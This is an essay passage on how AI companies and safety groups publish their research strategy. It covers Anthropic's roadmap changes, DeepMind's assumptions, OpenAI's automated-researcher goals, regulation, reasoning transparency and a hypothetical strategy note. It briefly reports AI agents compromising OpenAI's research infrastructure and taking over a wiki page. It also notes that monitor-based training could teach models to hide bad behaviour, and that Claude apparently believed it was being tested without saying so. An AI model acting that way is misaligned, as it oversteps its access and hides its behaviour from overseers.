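One of the most useful published explanations is about Anthropic's research environment. In May, Anthropic moved the project's deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could first work on ordinary security improvements across the company, which it expected to do more for safety. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks, which have no direct connection to the outside world, would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. A student about to start a thesis on isolated networks would want to know this, and could read it while Anthropic's project was still going on.

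By October Anthropic had built a prototype and was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It did not mention its earlier doubts. The plan may be compatible with those doubts, since isolating a finished model is probably easier than isolating a whole research operation, but readers have to guess whether the company changed its mind.

The alignment goal matters more for research strategy. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of Claude's training data against Claude's constitution, its public statement of how the model should behave. It also planned to assess the model's behaviour, including with interpretability, and to test its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline. It is reconsidering which goals are most effective for alignment and has promised to publish more of its thinking later.

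Anthropic did much of what it had planned. Interpretability evidence appears in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' capabilities and safety. But Anthropic tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It seems to have fallen short on a part of the goal it had been highly confident of achieving, whereas it had been less sure about interpretability. The archive lists the goal as "retired", so someone who checked only the status would not know about the shortfall.

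Anthropic also stopped routinely checking the training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That result is useful, but it could mean either that the data was fine or that the check was bad at finding problems. Anthropic could find out which by planting bad examples in the data and seeing whether the check catches them. The log does not mention such a test or give the sample size, so another company could not tell whether to drop the same check.

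In July, Anthropic changed its deadline for updating its public constitution. It had promised to do so within 90 days of relevant internal updates, and now promises to do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. The company called this a clarification, but the 90 days now start later. Outsiders can notice this only because Anthropic kept the old wording available.

A company can meet a goal without revealing its reasoning. Anthropic finished its data report on time, but the report is internal, so the public knows only that it exists. Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal because it expected other internal processes to provide enough pressure, and said it would publish its thinking separately.

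The Roadmap is even less informative about how Anthropic chooses research directions. Anthropic's interpretability team spent much of 2026 moving towards work with quicker safety benefits, but outsiders learned why from the team's own post in December rather than from the Roadmap. The Roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since October, though its closing section still lists alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to be doing consistently by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic thinks that could happen as soon as early 2027.

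### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund wrote before most of this happened. At first they disliked the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they became more positive as they studied it. They thought the Roadmap's concrete goals would make it easier to judge whether the company's plans were realistic and whether it was making progress. They hoped other companies would publish roadmaps too, but feared those companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the extra transparency.

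Their main worry about the Roadmap was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they compared to "grading its own homework". The log partly supports them. Anthropic openly moved the May deadline ten days before it arrived, and volunteered that its alignment tests had fallen short. But it also decided to retire the alignment goal without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Its policy is to try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but outsiders would have to take its word on whether it followed that policy here.

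External review fills only part of this gap. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers extremely capable models and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A separate yearly review checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but doesn't assess whether its goals were good. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could also commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the Roadmap's goals. Outsiders would then learn more about its priorities than they can from a list of goals, because a company can list a goal and give it almost no resources.

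### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind has published more of its reasons, but no log. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how four beliefs about the future of AI shaped the company's approach.

| Assumption | Consequence for the research |
|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental limits AI to human-level ability | People cannot supervise it alone, so AI has to help |
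| Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 | Concentrate on methods that fit easily into current training |
| AI may speed up its own development | AI may have to take on more of the safety work |
| Abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually | Test methods as models improve, and leave the most powerful systems for later |

This gives critics something specific to criticize. Someone who expects sudden jumps in ability can see why such jumps would threaten the plan, since a method that works on this year's models might fail on the next ones without warning. A student drawn to mathematical guarantees of safety can see why the company gives them less weight. Shah and colleagues think such approaches may be more robust, but are not sure they will be ready in time. If the student expects powerful AI to take longer, they may reasonably keep pursuing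 them.

Shah and colleagues also explain why they exclude some harms. They leave out accidents in which an AI does not know that it is causing harm, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to greatly reduce those risks. They also leave out harms that arise from many people, companies and AI systems interacting, because one developer can do little about them without new rules or institutions. Neither exclusion means that the problem is unimportant, and the second could even be a reason for a newcomer to work on that problem outside an AI company.

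Some of the reasoning is useful for individual projects. The company plans to monitor its models for bad behaviour, but Shah and colleagues warn that using the monitor to train a model could teach the model to hide that behaviour. The hypothetical probe team has the same worry about its probes, and could cite this passage to explain it to newcomers with little extra writing.

Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect it to change. Their paper records only what they believed when they wrote it, so readers can't tell which of the four assumptions the company still holds. Adding a page once a year with any changes to the table above, and the evidence for them, would take far less work than the original paper.

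### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's best-known dated goals are for AI capabilities. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company was aiming for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company met the first goal on time by its own measurements. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The deadline for the automated researcher is now March 2028.

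The post contains a lot of evidence about how OpenAI works. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at customer prices. However, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the definition, since interns need help too, but OpenAI did not say what success rate would count as reaching the goal. Outsiders therefore can't check the result as they can follow Anthropic's jailbreak comparison.

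In 2022 OpenAI planned to build an AI that would do alignment research, and critics objected that it would also speed up capabilities research. OpenAI's new goal openly includes both kinds of research. The company argues that an automated researcher could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI, but adds that this does not make rapid self-improvement desirable. It is candid that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement. Its account is less helpful to someone choosing an alignment project, because OpenAI says little about which problems come first beyond the safety problems it already sees in coding agents.

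The post also describes OpenAI's restrictions on its own research. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it further restricted its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. The following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore mostly move the work to others, which matters to anyone designing a policy to slow AI development.

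OpenAI has been less forthcoming about some failures. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged a few days earlier that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had not disclosed the incident. Outsiders need to know about failures, as well as goals and successes, to judge whether the company's plan is safe.

### Companies that publish less

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is an extreme case of a company publishing little about its safety priorities. In a launch statement of a few short paragraphs, the company said it would have a single product, a safe superintelligence, and would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. It did not name a research direction or explain how it would know that safety was ahead. Sutskever had helped lead a team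 at OpenAI that published its assumptions, so these omissions probably reflect a choice about secrecy more than a lack of ideas.

The company is not among the nine graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public information. Five companies also answered a survey, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

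eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 points, or a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Existential safety, which covers preparations for severe AI failures, is the category closest to a grade for strategy. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in that category, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

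The same three companies did much better on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and the other two a B−. This suggests that the reviewers found plenty to read but were still not convinced that the companies were prepared. The failing grades are harder to interpret, because the reviewers depend so heavily on public information that a company with a good but secret plan could get the same F as a company with no plan. That gives companies a reason to publish something, but a newcomer can't tell from the grade alone whether the published reasoning is any good.

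### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they protect their models from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. In addition, they must tell the state about serious safety incidents and send it their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

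The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework for managing severe risks. They also send regulators a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

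Both sets of rules therefore require companies to explain some of their reasoning about the risks of particular models and the measures against them, but not why they prefer one alignment method to another. Suppose a company moved half its interpretability researchers to monitoring because it had lost faith in their work. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, but if the framework had never relied on interpretability, the company would not have to explain the move.

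Anthropic says its Roadmap gives the public much more detail than existing laws require, and it meets its legal duties through a separate document, so it could probably withdraw the Roadmap without breaking the law. But if the law were extended to research priorities, companies would have lawyers check every stated doubt, and researchers might become reluctant to write down hunches they expected to abandon soon.

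OpenAI has proposed a narrower legal requirement that AI companies publicly track their progress towards AI that can improve itself. Safety researchers could use those figures to judge how much time they have, which affects whether a five-year project is worth starting. They would still have to ask the companies' own researchers which safety problems the companies expect to solve in that time.

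## How should a group write up its reasoning so that outsiders can use it?

A strategy document can be honest and still leave readers unsure how far to trust it. Anthropic's change log, for example, does not give the sample size behind the company's decision to stop routinely checking its training data. Luke Muehlhauser, who while at the Singularity Institute had doubted that strategy write-ups were worth the time, wrote a guide to this problem for Open Philanthropy in December 2017. He called the remedy "reasoning transparency".

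### Claims, confidence and support

Muehlhauser wanted to help readers work out how much an analysis should change their minds. He mainly recommended that authors open with a summary that links each main point to the section defending it, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

He admitted that his own report on carbohydrates and obesity had not made clear that randomised trials counted most. A safety group could make the same mistake by giving six reasons for studying probes without saying which one, if false, would lead it to drop the work. A critic might then spend a week refuting a reason the group didn't need.

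Words such as "likely" are an easy way to express confidence, but readers interpret them differently, so Muehlhauser suggested using probabilities for the claims that matter most. Open Philanthropy did this when it estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because its case for prioritising AI depended on that claim. For a minor claim about insomnia treatments, Muehlhauser wrote "plausibly", because one to three more hours of research would not have affected his conclusions.

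He listed 17 kinds of support, including a careful reading of studies the author is qualified to assess, a vague impression from talking to experts, and a source the author can no longer remember. These distinctions would help newcomers a lot. Two groups may both be 70% sure that probes will fail, one because it ran the experiment and the other because a respected colleague said so. If five groups heard it from the same colleague, their agreement is hardly more convincing than that colleague's opinion.

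Muehlhauser also recommends describing how the author reached a conclusion, even when this is unflattering. In a report on which animals are conscious, he warned readers that he had held his four key assumptions before he started. He also told them that he had chosen his probabilities by intuition and only afterwards filled in a table of the factors that seemed to explain them. Safety groups probably need to give such warnings often, because it is easy to choose a project first and work out its theory of change later. The hypothetical probe team, for instance, should mention that two of its members wrote their theses on probes.

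Writing up reasoning this way can take a lot of work. GiveWell's review of one malaria charity had 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thought that most analysts should not go that far. They can often just write "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", or admit that they cannot summarise their reasons. A group could abuse that admission by attributing its whole strategy to private conversations. One Open Philanthropy post that Muehlhauser quotes avoided this by separating the well-supported parts of its argument from those that relied on information the author could not fully share.

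### Predictions that could prove a group wrong

The reader who made 13 points about OpenAI's 2022 plan asked for stated assumptions, predictions that could refute them, and a way to change course. The predictions are the easiest part to do badly, because a prediction can come true and still provide little information.

Suppose the probe team thinks there is a 50% chance that probes will keep working once developers train large models against them. It plans to test this on a small model first. The team gives probes a 90% chance of passing the small test if they will keep working on large models, and a 40% chance if they won't. By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise the team's estimate from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20), or 69%. A failure would lower it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 14%.

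The team could instead predict that its probes will catch most of the planted lies in a model that nobody has trained against the probes. If success is 90% likely whether or not probes still work after such training, it leaves the team's estimate that they do at 50%. One critic of OpenAI's plan similarly argued that a model's good behaviour is hardly evidence of alignment if the model would behave well whether or not it was aligned.

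Vague claims should come with predictions too. Muehlhauser described seven medical trials as "only moderately pragmatic", roughly meaning that they only partly resembled ordinary practice. In a footnote, he predicted how the trials would do on a specific test of that resemblance, so that readers could check what he meant. A safety group that calls its results "promising" could likewise predict what an independent researcher would find by repeating the experiment with another model.

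The group should say who will check the prediction, when they will check it, and what the group will do if the prediction fails. Ideally, the checker would be someone who has not spent years on the project.

### Who signs, and when

If an organisation signs a strategy, outsiders know how it intends to spend its money and staff time. But its staff have to agree on the text first, and mistakes damage the whole organisation's reputation. GiveWell feared that poorly researched or badly worded posts would "erode the brand", because readers would have to check everything or trust GiveWell less, and most were too busy to check. A funder had told GiveWell's blogger that it did not want to publish its reasons because they weren't up to academic standards.

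A researcher who signs alone can publish a hunch without committing anyone else to it, but outsiders may not know whether the group agrees. When Rob Bensinger explained in 2022 that MIRI had no plan, he noted that colleagues had given him input but that he was speaking for himself. One reader objected that MIRI was more than Yudkowsky and Soares, and asked whether its other researchers agreed. The reader then remembered that Soares ran MIRI, which a newcomer might not have known, and assumed that his public comments were its position.

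Lindsey's recent update on Anthropic's interpretability team is a good compromise because it has one named author but describes the whole team's priorities. A small group could add a sentence saying which members disagree and with what.

Groups also have to decide how long to wait before publishing. Newcomers benefit most from immediate publication, but a short delay gives the authors time to correct mistakes and remove anything sensitive. Evan Hubinger, who had kept his research at MIRI public, later published after such a delay at Anthropic. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) was adapted from an internal document that was about a month old. In it, he explained why he thought current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. He thanked 19 people for discussions and feedback, including Jan Leike and Buck Shlegeris.

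Suppose 20 newcomers a year, spread evenly, start work on a direction that a group has privately dropped. About two of them will start before they can hear the news if the group waits a month to announce it, and all 20 will if it waits a year. Waiting can prevent false alarms, as Leike's worried memo of early 2025 shows, but a group that waits until it feels certain may never publish. It would do better to set a deadline, when it makes the decision, to announce it within a month or two.

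### Sharing with a trusted circle

Some reasoning is useful to other researchers but too risky to publish, and researchers already share drafts of it informally. One LessWrong commenter had heard that a fair amount of AI strategy work circulated this way, and thought outsiders could join the private discussions, push to make them public, or start a separate public discussion. The commenter guessed that a separate discussion would be best, because people who work in different settings have different blind spots. Another participant thought ten people could keep one going if they were active enough.

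Conjecture's three tiers of secrecy were mainly a way to contain information, so they don't help a stranger who has a risky idea and nobody to tell. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), by a researcher posting as porby, proposes a private central hub for such people. Anyone could easily submit a question or a paper, but readers would need approval and would be legally bound to secrecy. A few people with wide access would review submissions and offer guidance, for example by warning someone that their project repeated existing work.

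porby then asked about a dozen people in the field what they thought. They said it might be useful if it caught on, but it did not solve a problem that any of them had. porby also expected people at large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. There were "zero enthusiastic takers" for coordinating the hub, so somebody would have to pay trusted, well-informed people to do that when they could be doing research.

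Another researcher suggested a simpler version in which independent researchers sign a secrecy agreement and join a safety lab's private workspace. The researcher admitted that few might join because academics want to publish, and that every new member could leak something. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* favours a single organisation where the best researchers can talk freely with each other but not with outsiders, and criticises MIRI for not living up to its potential in this role.

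These schemes mostly help people who can already show that they are trustworthy. One commenter on porby's post had started research a few days earlier and wanted feedback to avoid "directions that are totally useless". They were recording ideas in a Slack channel where a mentor could reply, but did not know whom to invite. porby wondered about a public list of people willing to answer occasional questions. Such a list would be much cheaper than a hub and would probably help more newcomers.

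Another commenter pointed out that a document is easier to keep out of future AI systems' training data if it was never public. A private circle offers this advantage more fully than redaction does. porby agreed that keeping documents out was worth some effort, but not if it made the system much harder to use. A group could share its few hazardous reasons only within the circle and publish the rest.

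### Essays and short notes

A long essay gives critics a detailed argument to examine. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by eight members of Google DeepMind's team, takes about 32 minutes to read, and Cammarata's essay on neurons takes 65. One advocate of long reports on AI strategy thought one-off papers of under 100 pages usually add little to strategic understanding, citing a series on semiconductor supply chains that only became convincing around the eighth paper, about two years in. A critic replied that the series' author had started with short papers, which other people could criticise before the author built on them. Starting with short papers suits AI safety better, because a group's views may well change before it finishes a 100-page report.

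People who expect powerful AI soon may not want to write at all. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that such a person might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Short notes are a reasonable answer to this, and Anthropic's researchers already use them for results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's update appeared in a series meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also publishes early findings that don't warrant a full paper. In January 2025 it published a list of recommended research directions, but its front-page summaries include no announcement that the team has given up on a direction.

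The earlier example about newcomers assumed that a write-up took three senior weeks, for a net gain of 1.3 person-months. A one-page note might take two days of senior time, which is worth about half a junior person-month. If it also redirected two people, the net gain would be about 4.3 person-months, and the group would need to be right only 52% of the time to break even. If the note was less persuasive and redirected only one person, the net gain would still be 1.9 person-months.

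The group can spend most of those two days explaining its advice. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* accepts that explaining nearly everything suits GiveWell, which exists mainly to make recommendations to the public. A safety group that tells newcomers what to avoid is also making a public recommendation.

### A strategy note for five people

A hypothetical group of five people could write such a note about its work on a real tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two trained models. One describes a language model's internal activity in words, and the other rebuilds the activity from that description. The researchers used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did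 not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the hypothetical group studies how often the descriptions are wrong.

> Ana wrote this strategy note on 1 December 2026, and we will review it on 1 June 2027. Three of the other four of us agree with it, and Tomas thinks we are too optimistic about companies. We plant known facts in small models and test whether written explanations of the models' internal activity get them right. AI companies could use our tests to avoid trusting a false explanation during a safety audit. That reduces risk only if four things happen, and each estimate assumes the earlier ones have happened. We give a 65% chance that our tests work on much larger models, based on two of our own experiments; 40% that a company uses them in an audit by the end of 2027, based on conversations at two companies; 60% that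 they expose an error the auditors would have missed, which is a vague impression; and 50% that the company then changes or delays a release, which is a guess. Together, that makes about 8%. We chose this direction because two of us had already built the software. We did not compare it carefully with others, and our grant pays only for this work until September 2027. We will stop if our tests miss more than half of the planted errors in a model ten times larger by 1 June. Priya, who joined last month, will run that check and publish the result. We advise against building another dataset of simple facts planted in small models, because every tool we try now gets at least 95% of them right, so a new dataset would probably not reveal anything (85% confident). This advice doesn't apply to anyone who can plant facts that a model has been trained to hide, and our dataset is still fine for a week's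 practice. We have dropped two ideas. In March we stopped using a model to grade explanations, because it rated fluent ones higher even when they were false. In August we stopped grading them by hand, because our two graders agreed only half the time. Better instructions might fix that, and we would like somebody to try. We have left out one training technique that might speed up capabilities research, the names of the companies, and our opinions of other groups. None of this affects our advice above, and our funder has read the full version.

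Newcomers will benefit most from the group's advice and its dropped ideas. A student can see why the group advises against another dataset and whether the exception applies to their own project. They can also see that grading by hand may be worth another attempt, and that anyone who uses a model to grade has to stop it from rewarding fluent mistakes. A list of abandoned projects without these reasons would have discouraged students from both grading methods equally.

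The estimates and the June check are more useful to critics, who can dispute one step without rejecting the whole plan. For example, a critic might argue that a company willing to use the tests is also likely to act on them, so 50% is too low. The critic might also notice that the group has set a stopping condition only for the first step, so the note doesn't commit it to anything if every company turns the tests down. Critics can use Tomas's disagreement to decide what to ask about first.

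Donors can use the same figures to decide what to fund. If further experiments made the group certain that its tests worked on large models, the overall chance would rise from about 8% to 12%. If persuading companies to cooperate doubled the chance of adoption to 80%, the overall chance would rise to about 16%. So a donor might prefer to fund a person who works with companies over another experimenter. The figures are too rough to settle the matter, but they give the donor and the group something specific to discuss. Donors can also see from the paragraph about the grant that the group has a financial reason to continue.

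All of these readers need to know what the group withheld. *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains that Open Philanthropy used a standing page for a similar purpose, linking to it whenever it decided against a detailed write-up. The invented group goes further and states that the missing material does not affect its advice. Outsiders have to take this partly on trust, because the funder who read the full version had already chosen to support the work. A researcher from another group, with no money in the project, would be a better person to check the claim.
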